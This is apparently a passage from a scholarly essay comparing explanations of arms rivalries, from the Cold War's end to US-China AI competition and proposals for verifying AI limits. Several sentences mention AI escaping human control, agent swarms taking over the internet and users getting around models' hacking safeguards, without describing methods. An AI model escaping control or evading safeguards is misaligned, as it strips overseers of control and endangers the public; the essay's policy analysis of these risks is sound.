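So far, most governments have carried on much as before, which fits the domestic explanation best. But the test is weak, because emissions in 2025 depended largely on power plants and cars bought years earlier. Other governments had also seen the United States leave and rejoin once, and may be waiting for the next president. If the American absence lasts and their policies then weaken, matching or learning will look more plausible.

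### Why arms are different

Climate policy is good evidence that governments can neglect a shared danger even when they don't fear each other. Owners of coal and oil have blocked climate policy, and people who profit from a weapon might likewise block limits on it, even if inspectors could end all distrust over it.

Climate policy is much poorer evidence about how governments behave when they are afraid. Sweden risked only some money and business by taxing carbon before most other countries, whereas a state that disarms alone may risk its independence. So even though governments often act on climate without waiting for others, that is little reason to expect them to do the same with weapons.

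Domestic interests in one country also affect those in another differently in climate policy than in an arms race. A larger arms programme in one country brings its rival's arms makers more orders, whereas burning more coal doesn't make a neighbour need more coal. Clean technology can even lead other countries to burn less coal without any trust between governments, because cheap Chinese solar panels reduce the value of coal plants abroad. Building fewer missiles reduces the value of a rival's missile factories only if the rival's government decides that it needs fewer too.

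## What the end of the Cold War shows

Between 1985 and 1991 the Soviet government decided that it needed fewer missiles, and its rivalry with the United States ended without a war. There was still no world authority to enforce agreements, and each country could still destroy the other with nuclear weapons, so something else must have changed.

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in March 1985, argued in his "new thinking" that neither superpower could be safe while the other felt threatened. In December 1987 he and Ronald Reagan signed a treaty that banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and let each side inspect the other's bases. According to Brookings (2016), the two countries eliminated 2,692 missiles by mid-1991. More than two-thirds of these were Soviet.

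In December 1988 Gorbachev announced at the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut 500,000 troops, about a tenth of its forces, without asking for anything in return. It would also withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. Communist governments there fell the following year, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, too late for its collapse to explain the 1988 concessions.

The explanations make different predictions about those concessions:

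| Explanation | What should have changed before the cuts | Who should have resisted them |
|---|---|---|
| Security dilemma | Each government's estimate of the other's intentions | Officials who still feared the other side |
| New ideas | The beliefs of Soviet leaders and their advisers | Officials who kept the old beliefs |
| Economic decline | The cost of continuing the rivalry | Few people who knew the figures |
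| Industries and agencies | Which groups held power in Moscow | Those who stood to lose money and posts |

### Costly signals

Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) explains how a distrusted state can prove that it is peaceful. Because an aggressive state would also claim to be peaceful, the distrusted state has to take a step that an aggressive one would be unwilling to risk. In Kydd's model, this works if trustworthy states will run greater risks than untrustworthy ones to achieve mutual restraint.

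Suppose American officials believed there was a 30 percent chance that the Soviet Union wanted only security. If a peaceful Soviet government was 90 percent likely to make a speech about peace, and a greedy one 80 percent likely, a speech would raise their estimate only to 33 percent. Now suppose a peaceful government was 50 percent likely to withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe, and a greedy one only 5 percent likely. A withdrawal would raise the estimate to 81 percent, well above the two-thirds needed for restraint in the earlier payoff example.

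American opinion changed after major Soviet concessions. Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983. In Moscow in May 1988, after the missile treaty and as Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan, he said he had been talking about another era. *Getting Your Message Across*, which examines nine Soviet attempts at reassurance, argues that American officials believed a signal when Soviet leaders risked their own political positions by sending it. If so, domestic opposition to a concession can make it more convincing abroad.

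Alan Collins, in *GRIT, Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War* (1998), asked whether Gorbachev had used graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT), in which one side makes a series of limited concessions on its own and invites the other to respond in kind. The American response was weak. In *Reply* (1999), Collins acknowledged that the Reagan administration seemed intent on "pocketing" the concessions and believed that its own toughness had produced them.

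That belief matters because a concession made under pressure reveals less about motives. If a greedy but nearly bankrupt Soviet government would have withdrawn the tanks 30 percent of the time, the withdrawal would have raised the American estimate only to 42 percent. If economic decline was severe enough to force the cuts, it would also have made them less reassuring.

The costly-signals account is weakest at explaining why Gorbachev moved first. In *Trust or verification*, Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016) trace his growing trust in the United States partly to his advisers and partly to his relationship with Reagan. But the Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests on its own in August 1985, three months before the two men met, and did not resume them for more than a year, while the United States continued testing.

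The payoff example suggests how a state can take such steps with little trust. A government with some protection if the other side raced while it held back needed trust of (1 + *b*)/2 to choose restraint, where *b* was its private benefit from racing. The Soviet Union's nuclear arsenal gave it that protection. If racing is a burden, *b* is negative. When *b* is −0.5, the government needs only 25 percent trust, and when *b* is −1, it does no worse by holding back even if the other side is certain to race.

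Anatoly Chernyaev, who became one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, wrote in his diary in January 1986 that "no one will attack us even if we disarm totally." Gorbachev was more worried about particular weapons, calling the new American missiles in West Germany "a gun pressed to our temple." He could still give up some weapons because so many others remained. Craig (2012) argues in *The end of the cold war and soviet collapse* that neither realist nor liberal accounts can succeed unless they make nuclear weapons central.

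### The cost of the rivalry

*Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth 2000) makes the best case for economic decline as an explanation. Soviet growth had slowed since 1960 and fell sharply from the mid-1970s. In the decade before Gorbachev took office, the American economy grew about 1 percentage point a year faster than the Soviet economy. Britain had lagged Germany by only 0.8 points a year between 1893 and 1913, yet this alarmed British leaders and changed their foreign policy.

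The Soviet Union also started out poorer than the United States. Its economy never exceeded 57 percent of the American one, even by a CIA estimate that many economists think too generous. Yet it spent 15–20 percent of its output on defence, at least four times the American share. It also subsidized Eastern Europe, which in return sent goods that were often too low in quality to sell elsewhere.

Brooks and Wohlforth add that Western companies were increasingly sharing research and spreading production across borders, especially in electronics and aerospace. The Soviet Union was shut out of this. In 1987 it produced 51,000 personal computers, compared with more than 8.6 million in the United States. Its exclusion helps explain why Moscow sought better relations with the West as well as lower spending.

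The strongest evidence comes from officials who disliked the new thinking. If the economic trouble mattered only to people with new ideas, traditionalists should have drawn different conclusions from it. Yet Marshal Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister who joined the failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991, later said that the Soviet Union absolutely had to get out of the Cold War. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a former chief of the General Staff, killed himself after the coup failed, leaving a note that everything he had worked for was destroyed. He too had concluded that the country could no longer afford the confrontation.

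Such men had a strong motive to claim that Gorbachev had given up a contest the Soviet Union could have continued, so their testimony to the contrary carries weight. English (2002), in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, gave it less weight and suspected that Yazov had supported the policy for the sake of his career. Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, replied that Yazov had commissioned a study of Russian military reforms as minister and particularly admired the troop cuts that followed the Crimean War.

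Timing also supports the economic explanation, though not for every decision. Gorbachev at first planned to increase military spending and escalated the war in Afghanistan. He became more radical in 1988, when his attempt to revive the economy had clearly failed and the budget deficit had reached almost 9 percent of output. The troop cut, which would save a lot of money, came that December.

The missile treaty fits less well, because it came a year earlier and scrapping finished missiles saves little. But Gorbachev had told the Politburo in October 1986 that another round of the arms race would be "beyond our capabilities". Akhromeyev told the American secretary of state, George Shultz, in December 1987 that Moscow had accepted a "lopsided" treaty because it could not remain isolated. He was negotiating at the time and may have wanted sympathy. Still, his remark suggests that even a treaty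 that saved little directly could serve an economic purpose.

### Why retreat?

A declining state does not have to retreat. Copeland's argument about decline suggests that such a state may become more dangerous because it expects to be weaker later. North Korea fell much further behind its rival than the Soviet Union did and responded by building nuclear weapons.

Brooks and Wohlforth looked for a serious hard-line alternative and found none. English offered the ideas of General Makhmut Gareev, a deputy chief of the General Staff, who wanted the Soviet Union to abandon costly clients in the Third World and stop matching every American weapon. But Gareev also favoured a smaller army and fewer troops in Eastern Europe, so his plan was a kind of retreat. It included a crash programme in military electronics, but by Gorbachev's account four-fifths of spending on science already went to the military,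 which left little to redirect.

Older Soviet leaders had already felt these limits. During the Polish crisis of 1980–81 they ruled out sending troops, and Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, reportedly said that the quota for interventions abroad was exhausted. This is good evidence that decline restrained even leaders who had no sympathy for new thinking.

The evidence that Soviet decline ruled out repression is weaker. In 1981 Moscow pressed the Polish government to impose martial law, which required no Soviet invasion. In 1989 Gorbachev did not press East European governments to do the same. Brooks and Wohlforth think he would have been happy to keep Eastern Europe if its citizens had not risen against their rulers. A more ruthless leader with the same budget could have tried harder to keep it. Decline therefore explains the wish to cut spending better than it explains the refusal to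 use force.

### Where the new ideas came from

Thomas Risse-Kappen argued that Western arms control experts and peace researchers passed ideas about mutual security to Soviet specialists through years of meetings. Power in Moscow was so centralized that these ideas had little influence on policy until a leader wanted them, and then they had a great deal. Jeffrey Checkel and Robert English also emphasize the role of Soviet intellectuals, whom Gorbachev and his allies brought into policymaking. Gorbachev's policy was Wendt's main example of how one state can change a rivalry.

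If the ideas were available earlier, their existence cannot explain why policy changed in the 1980s. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* gives an example from the Soviet army. Plans for a war in Europe assumed that troops would advance 150 kilometres a day. Studies for the General Staff in 1968 and 1972 found that they could not advance even 50 kilometres a day on a nuclear battlefield, and that most would die of radiation poisoning. Party doctrine still required war plans to end in victory, so this conclusion stayed among the planners for more than a decade.

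In 1985 Akhromeyev and a few colleagues secretly drafted a plan to abolish nuclear weapons. They presented it only after Gorbachev had met Reagan in Geneva that November and learned that Reagan also wanted to abolish them. Gorbachev made the plan public in January 1986. The officers also had a traditional motive, because abolition would have removed American missiles from Europe and left the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces in place. Gorbachev later went much further than they intended, giving up the new Oka missile and cutting the conventional forces too.

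The plan's history counts against a simple contrast between enlightened civilians and backward generals. Akhromeyev's knowledge of nuclear war and the economy led him to a proposal that kept a Soviet advantage, and Gorbachev's contribution was his willingness to give up that advantage. Brooks and Wohlforth accept that ideas may explain particular decisions like these but doubt that ideas were the main reason for the general retreat. English agrees that decline was necessary for the retreat but denies that it was enough to cause it.

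### How the arms industry lost

Under Leonid Brezhnev, industry had often prevailed over the armed forces. A Soviet official told American interviewers that the defence minister and a few party secretaries for defence decided to deploy the SS-20, the main missile that the 1987 treaty later eliminated, under strong pressure from the missile designers and without expert advice. If officials and designers like these drove the rivalry, it is surprising that they lost so much within three years of Gorbachev taking power.

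One explanation for the end of the Cold War is a change in the Soviet ruling coalition. Snyder (1988) argued that Gorbachev's economic programme needed trade with the West and cheaper military policies, and that the armed forces had lost their powerful place in the coalition. Gorbachev also weakened them when he could. After a West German teenager landed a light aircraft beside Red Square in May 1987, Gorbachev replaced the defence minister with Yazov.

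Economic decline may also have broken the old bargain by making it a loss for the groups that had agreed to it. In the earlier logrolling example, three groups each paid 9 for a project worth 10. If a weaker economy raises each group's share of the total cost from a tenth to an eighth, each pays 11.25 and would be better off if no projects were funded. But each would still gain 6.25 if only its own project were funded. Brooks and Wohlforth found this pattern among Soviet officials, who accepted the need for cuts but fought for particular weapons.

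The defence industry also lost more slowly than it seems, since military spending kept rising until 1988. Oleg Baklanov, the party secretary for the industry, kept arguing that the burden was much smaller than Gorbachev said. He, Yazov and the head of the KGB joined the 1991 coup, risking their lives to stop the Soviet Union from breaking up. They had taken no comparable risk to stop cuts to missiles or troops. Their interest in the arms race was probably real but weaker than their commitment to the state. By Fearon's test, the cuts themselves are poor evidence for a domestic explanation, because a unified Soviet state with a failing economy might have made them too.

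### What one case can separate

Soviet decline, a new leader, his advisers' ideas and American reassurance came within a few years of each other. Nobody can rerun 1985 with a healthy Soviet economy or a different general secretary, so Brooks and Wohlforth conclude that decline made retreat the most likely response, but not a certain one. This is sensible, but one outcome cannot show whether the probability of retreat was 60 percent or 95 percent.

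Researchers can learn more by dividing the case into smaller decisions. The refusal to invade Poland came before Gorbachev, so neither his ideas nor his trust in Reagan can explain it. The testing halt came before the two leaders met, and the troop cut followed the failure of Gorbachev's first economic reforms. These comparisons suggest that Soviet decline set the general direction of policy, and that Gorbachev was the reason the retreat went so far and involved so little force. Trust better explains how the United States came to accept the change. But the decisions are not independent tests of these explanations, because each one altered the conditions for the next.

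The General Staff's archives remain closed, and Kramer, in *Ideology and the Cold War*, doubts that even complete archives could fully vindicate either realism or an ideological explanation. Private papers can show that Gorbachev both worried about money and believed in mutual security, but not what he would have done if only one of these had been true.

The end of the Cold War counts against the claim that anarchy and nuclear weapons keep great powers constantly hostile. It also raises doubts about Jervis's view that the Cold War was a deep security dilemma that diplomacy could not resolve. The missile treaty came more than a year before the first partly competitive Soviet elections, so the two sides could cut weapons while their political systems were still very different. Jervis could reply that the wider conflict ended only when the Soviet Union stopped defending its system abroad.

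Later events are also hard to interpret, because several possible causes changed at once. Russia's economy recovered after 2000 and its rivalry with the United States returned, as one would expect if economic weakness had caused its earlier retreat. But Russia also had a new leader by then, and many Russians believed that the West had taken their country's concessions for granted.

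## What drives the competition between the United States and China over AI

People disagree about whether the United States and China are racing each other in AI. The answer depends partly on what they would be racing to build. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would handle most mental tasks at least as well as the most capable people, and superintelligence would be far more capable still. A country can compete hard over chips, drones and factory robots without trying to build either.

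### Fear of a decisive lead

The security dilemma would be severe if the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the rest, as Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. AI systems already do a lot of the programming for new ones. If each generation speeds up work on the next, a small lead could quickly become a large one. Some analysts worry that the leader could then find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missiles, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The rival would lose its ability to retaliate, which Jervis thought had made the nuclear rivalry safer.

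James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures available to a nuclear state. Rendall and his co-authors answer that a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could still make governments quick to fire in a crisis. They think preventive war is less likely while officials regard superintelligence as science fiction, and would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a race would also raise the stakes of the dispute over the island, which could already lead to war.

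A lead in AI can be decisive only if it lasts long enough for a country to use it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that leads in AI don't last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. The narrowing gap is good evidence about AI so far, but weaker evidence about a period in which AI speeds up its own development. If progress became ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

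The third danger in the title of Rendall's article, that humanity could lose control of what it builds, changes the payoff example. In that example, a government valued mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a two-sided race at 2 and holding back while the other side raced at 0. If the government thinks it could never recover from falling behind, and so values the last outcome at −20, it has to be about 96 percent sure of the other side's restraint before holding back itself. If it also thinks that any race could end in disaster for everyone, and so takes 10 off each of the three outcomes in which somebody races, the threshold falls back to 67 percent.

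| What a government believes about advanced AI | Trust needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| It brings ordinary advantages | 67% |
| The first country to build it gains a decisive lead | 96% |
| It brings a decisive lead, but any race to it could be a disaster for everyone | 67% |

The last row assumes that a race by one country is as dangerous as a race by two. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety. If a lone leader could avoid the danger completely, the threshold in the last row would be 92 percent. Rendall and his co-authors object that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes that China would not attack first and that Washington would actually use its lead to make AI safe.

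American officials have disagreed about which row of the table describes their situation. Joe Biden's advisers came to believe that a decisive lead was possible, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Some of Donald Trump's advisers are closer to the first row, including Sriram Krishnan, who called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that robots will not take over the world, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Taken literally, the two remarks put him in the second row, where restraint needs the most trust.

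Inspection is the usual remedy for a security dilemma because it reduces how much governments need to trust each other. But nobody can count AI systems the way satellites counted missile silos, and tests of what the systems can do are imprecise. Inspection would therefore help the United States and China less, even if both wanted only to be safe.

### Whether China is racing

Rendall and his co-authors judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and Chinese leaders do not talk in public as if they were trying to reach it first.

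In "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, makes the best-known case against the idea that the United States and China are racing for dominance in AI. He compares American talk of a race with how people in China describe and develop AI. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025), he concludes that the story of a race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one, because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. In his view, the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American.

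Chinese planning documents mostly support him. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through existing industries. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning body, has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, but Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

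Public documents are limited evidence, since a government with a secret programme to build AGI would not describe it in a Five-Year Plan. Stronger evidence against such a programme is that China has made no concerted effort to bring its computing power under central control, which a state programme would probably need to do. Even this might reflect limited resources. Kwan Yee Ng, who works for an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, notes that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so putting all their resources into ever-larger models would make little sense. If a shortage of chips explains Chinese restraint, that restraint reveals less about China's intentions, just as Soviet cuts revealed less about Soviet intentions if economic decline had forced them.

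In 2017 China's State Council set a goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. China's 2019 defence white paper stated that intelligent warfare was on the horizon, and its armed forces are developing AI for military use. Amadori and colleagues add that the Bank of China announced an investment of 1 trillion yuan in AI and robotics, and that the authorities have reportedly told leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States in case they gave away secrets or were detained.

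Some Chinese scholars also describe AI as a contest. *China's AI Strategy* (Di, 2025) discusses "Sino-US strategic competition in the age of artificial intelligence", and Di often exchanges views with officials at several Chinese ministries. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) argues that ChatGPT's success made China anxious about losing ground to the United States. This weakens the claim that Americans invented the rivalry, because the anxiety was about a real American product.

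Most of this evidence concerns military and industrial uses of AI, not superintelligence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* contrasts American companies' pursuit of AGI with several other races in China. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, told Transformer that Chinese developers were competing on efficiency, on how widely people use their systems and on putting AI into machines. So the race to superintelligence seems to be the "fiction", while the two countries' military and commercial competition is real. Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, describes two races that nobody controls, one between companies and one between the superpowers.

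The distinction may not keep anyone safe. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself accepts that governments that doubt superintelligence may do some of the same things as those that believe in it, just to stay ahead in an important technology. Two countries could therefore both move closer to superintelligence without either trying to build it.

American policy may also be creating the competitor that Washington fears. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how, around 2021 and 2022, American concern about the misuse of AI in general turned into concern about China reaching AGI first. In October 2022, Washington restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* calls the exchange of American controls and Chinese responses a "snowball effect" and warns that a cornered China would look for leverage elsewhere, possibly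 over Taiwan.

Jervis would call this a spiral. Constructivists would add that the two governments learn from each exchange to see themselves as racers. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge, examines where the arms race metaphor came from and how it has influenced policy. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, some contributors worry more about the metaphor becoming self-fulfilling than about whether it is accurate. These warnings are plausible but hard to test, because China's efforts to make its own chips could be a response to American rhetoric, to American export controls or to neither.

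### The companies that promoted the race

If the race to superintelligence is largely an American idea, industry is an obvious possible source. "When the Chips Are Down" (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, traces how technology companies used the idea of a race with China to argue for policies they wanted. Transformer's article, by one of the four, is based largely on that paper.

The article gives many examples of American technology companies and investors citing China in arguments about government policy. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned senators that restricting facial recognition would leave American companies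 behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". In its 2025 advice to the Trump administration, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in support of every proposal.

Snyder would call this a strategic myth, and the companies had reasons to spread it. But they used it to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants strict limits on selling advanced chips to China. Nvidia, which designs the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in November 2025 that China would win the AI race, partly because of export restrictions. *Is China about to win the AI race* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he soon revised this to China being "nanoseconds behind".

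The industry as a whole cannot explain US chip policy, although particular companies might. Biden's administration restricted chip sales to China with support from a group of researchers, foundations and executives who expected AGI soon. Trump's advisers had ties to a different group of investors and companies, and his administration let Nvidia resume selling some chips to China. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that national security experts objected to these sales, which resumed around the time the administration published an AI plan subtitled "Winning the Race".

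By Fearon's test, the 2022 controls are weak evidence of industry's influence, because a unified American state that expected a decisive lead would have restricted chips without any lobbying. Such a state would be much less likely to sell its rival the chips, so the sales are better evidence for a domestic explanation. They are also evidence that Washington was not acting mainly out of fear. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, defended the sales on strategic grounds, arguing that Chinese AI running on American chips is better than a Chinese chip industry. This argument is reasonable if AGI is far away.

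More generally, the research behind the Transformer article collects cases in which companies used the argument and officials did what the companies wanted, so it cannot show what officials would have done if companies had not used it. The article also discloses that Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for some of the organizations that shaped Biden's policy. The disclosure is somewhat to the article's credit, since the article criticizes that policy.

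For *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) read the testimony from six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, grouped statements by theme, and found three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators repeated. The first two were that AI will bring enormous benefits and that nobody can stop it. The third, which Leach called "AI nationalism", was that American companies are building technology that serves the country's values and interests. An Nvidia executive, for instance, told senators to weigh security and abuse against "preserving the U.S. lead", and Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the Communist Party's values.

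Senators and executives used similar language in the hearings, but this doesn't show who learned it from whom. Coons could have formed his opinion of the Chinese Communist Party independently of Nvidia. Leach also gives two different totals for the witnesses. By one count, ten of the sixteen "participants" were from industry, but Leach elsewhere mentions 21 people, which would put industry just under half. The list classes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio as partly industry, although he had called for a pause in training the most powerful models.

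Abiri asks whether giving up regulation would make a country safer even if the race is real. He calls this trade the "Regulation Sacrifice". It makes sense only if a technological lead lasts, rules slow innovation considerably and racing without safeguards improves security. Abiri rejects all three assumptions and concludes that the idea survives because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want a simple story. The conclusion does not quite follow, because a frightened government can also adopt a policy that makes it less safe, as the security dilemma predicts.

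### The call for a slowdown in September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. He warned that within six to twelve months, swarms of AI agents could be able to take over the internet. He said one company acting alone would not be enough, and called for common safety standards among democracies and negotiations with China. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI backed him. Trump called the warnings a hoax and said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*.

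If the simplest version of the industry explanation were right, we would expect the opposite. Companies that profit from a race would resist limits, and a government that follows their wishes would agree to limits when the companies asked for them.

One answer is that the companies were mainly racing each other. *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下"鸿门宴"* (Huxiu, 2026), by the Chinese commentator Li Yuhua, takes this view and calls their situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them would like some relief from the cost of competing but none dares to slow down first. If each would rather slow down with the others than race ahead alone, the situation is closer to a stag hunt. In either case, the companies would want a rule that binds everyone. Sacks replied that a company frightened by its own models could simply slow down by itself, which ignores each company's fear of being the first to do so.

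Sacks had a stronger point about motives. He accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", or rules that suit established companies and keep newer ones out. Li also finds motives for Anthropic, whose safety methods could become the industry's standard; OpenAI, which could put off its next round of spending; and Musk, who could gain time for xAI to catch up. These motives are all possible, but anyone looking for self-interest could also have found it if the companies had opposed a slowdown. A motive is better evidence when someone uses it to predict a company's position in advance.

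The companies were also less united than they appeared. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had helped launch a political fund that raised more than $100 million to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda". Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells chips to most of the competitors, said the risks were overblown, and Trump telephoned him during a conference to agree. The government may have sided with one part of the industry against another. However, nobody has shown that Nvidia changed Trump's mind, and he had favoured light regulation since returning to office.

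The security dilemma explains Trump's answer fairly well if he meant what he said. But Amodei shared his fear of China, warning in the essay that Americans and everyone else would be in serious danger if China took the lead (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). He disagreed with Trump mainly about whether AI could escape human control, which is the difference between the second and third rows of the table. This shows that fear of a rival does not by itself determine what position someone takes.

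Electoral incentives worked both for and against a slowdown in AI. Congressional elections were less than seven weeks off and voters were turning against AI and the data centres that run it, so politicians had some reason to support one. Li writes that the effect of data centres on household electricity bills had become an issue in Ohio's Senate race. Li argues that Trump brought up China to suppress that debate, much as Kaufmann thought the Bush administration had changed the question about Iraq. Trump may instead have believed that AI was driving economic growth and expected voters to reward him for it.

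Ideology also affected how Americans described the danger. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that Altman and Amodei have both said democratic countries should develop AGI before authoritarian ones. American leaders show no comparable fear of a British lead, although Hassabis runs his laboratory from London. This difference could reflect ideology, but it could also be because the laboratory belongs to an American company and Britain is much weaker than China.

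In June, Trump had signed an order that let companies decide whether the government would review their new models, Garekar notes. His objection in September therefore seems to have been more to compulsory limits than to outside scrutiny in general.

### Why Beijing heard a threat

In his essay, Amodei also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to act against smuggling and China's use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. The state-run Global Times cited Chinese experts who said that both American supporters and opponents of a slowdown aimed to contain China.

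Li compares Amodei's proposal for a slowdown to the banquet at Hongmen in Chinese history, where the host's adviser planned to have the guest killed. If China joined, it might have to accept American tests and monitoring of its computing power, which would limit its ability to catch up. If it refused, Americans would blame it for rejecting its responsibility for safety. Li notes that Amodei compared his idea to the Soviet-American talks on limiting strategic weapons, but the Soviet Union was then roughly equal to the United States and in some ways ahead.

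Distrust alone could explain this reading. Suppose Beijing sees a 30 percent chance that the Americans would accept limits fair to both sides. If Americans who would accept such limits were 80 percent likely to call for a slowdown, and Americans who only wanted to keep their lead were 60 percent likely to, the call would raise Beijing's estimate to just 36 percent. Amodei also couldn't commit Washington to anything. The US president had rejected the idea, so there was little sign that an agreement would be ratified at home, in Putnam's terms.

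Easing the chip controls would have been a more convincing signal, but Amodei wanted to keep them because he thought a Chinese lead would be dangerous. If Americans feel safe only while they are ahead, and the Chinese cannot feel safe while they are behind, the two countries are in a deep security dilemma that better inspection would not resolve. The dilemma may not be that deep yet, since Amodei also wrote that slowing down globally would require cooperation with China, and nobody has tested what terms Beijing would accept.

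### The Pentagon and the Commerce Department

American agencies have used their powers over AI in ways that are not fully consistent with a national effort to beat China. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any such restrictions and, after talks broke down, designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to Li, OpenAI soon went ahead with work on the Pentagon's classified networks.

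A government that cared only about staying ahead of China would hesitate to penalize one of its leading AI companies. Allison's account of agencies explains such a penalty better, because armed services want control over their own work and dislike suppliers who set conditions. But a unified state might also refuse to let a company decide how the military fights.

The dispute also counts against the view that Anthropic's interest in safety is only commercial, since the company accepted a fight with a large customer. Li suggests that Anthropic was cultivating a reputation for principle, which may be partly right, although this was an expensive way to do it.

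In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks. Officials feared that users could get around the models' safeguards against hacking. Garekar points out that the government had to use export law because the United States has no law specifically on AI safety. Allison's organizational model would predict this response, since officials facing a new problem used a procedure they already had.

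The order also suggests that more than a determination to race drove the refusal in September. Three months earlier, the same administration had been willing to take America's most advanced models off the market despite Chinese competition. Perhaps it saw a specific security flaw as more urgent than a general warning about AI. It may also have preferred a power it could use case by case to a rule that would bind the government too.

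### What is visible inside China

Chinese agencies also seem to describe AI in ways that match their jobs. The National Development and Reform Commission emphasizes growth, and the Foreign Ministry emphasizes cooperation. The head of the Ministry of State Security, which is responsible for intelligence and political security, has called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks. Zeng reports that after ChatGPT appeared, the government feared for both the Communist Party's ideological control and China's position against the United States, and regulated generative AI to protect stability at home.

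A government may restrict chatbots to protect its own authority. This domestic reason for restraint would exist even if the United States trusted China completely, and it is close to the fear of subversion in Haas's theory. But such a government will not necessarily slow down military AI, which its citizens never use.

There is some evidence that American policy affects these debates. Samm Sacks, an American researcher on Chinese technology policy, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line about a race for "global dominance" made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. This is a single second-hand remark, but it fits the idea that hawks in one country strengthen hawks in the other.

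Nobody outside the Chinese government can say how its ministries and companies bargain with each other, or whether any of them exaggerate the American threat to get money. The United States publishes lobbying records and Senate testimony, and its disappointed officials talk to reporters, whereas China publishes plans after the arguments are over. Researchers who look for domestic interests behind the race will therefore find mostly American ones, even if Chinese ones are just as strong. American analysts made a similar mistake about the Soviet arms industry during the Cold War.

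## What each explanation implies for governing AI risk

Each explanation of the rivalry implies a different remedy, and a remedy for the wrong problem can waste years or make a country less safe. If the United States and China resist limits on AI because they distrust each other, they need ways to check on each other. But inspectors in Chinese data centres will not help much if American companies or agencies are blocking limits.

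### Verification and reassurance

Verification would reduce how much governments need to trust each other. Inspectors could count advanced chips and the data centres that house them, or test what the finished models can do.

Chips are easier to count, since few factories can make them and large data centres are hard to hide. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that better algorithms will probably let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, so a limit on chips would slowly lose its effect. Tests of models measure the danger more directly, but their results are uncertain, and a government would have to give foreigners access to its most valuable systems.

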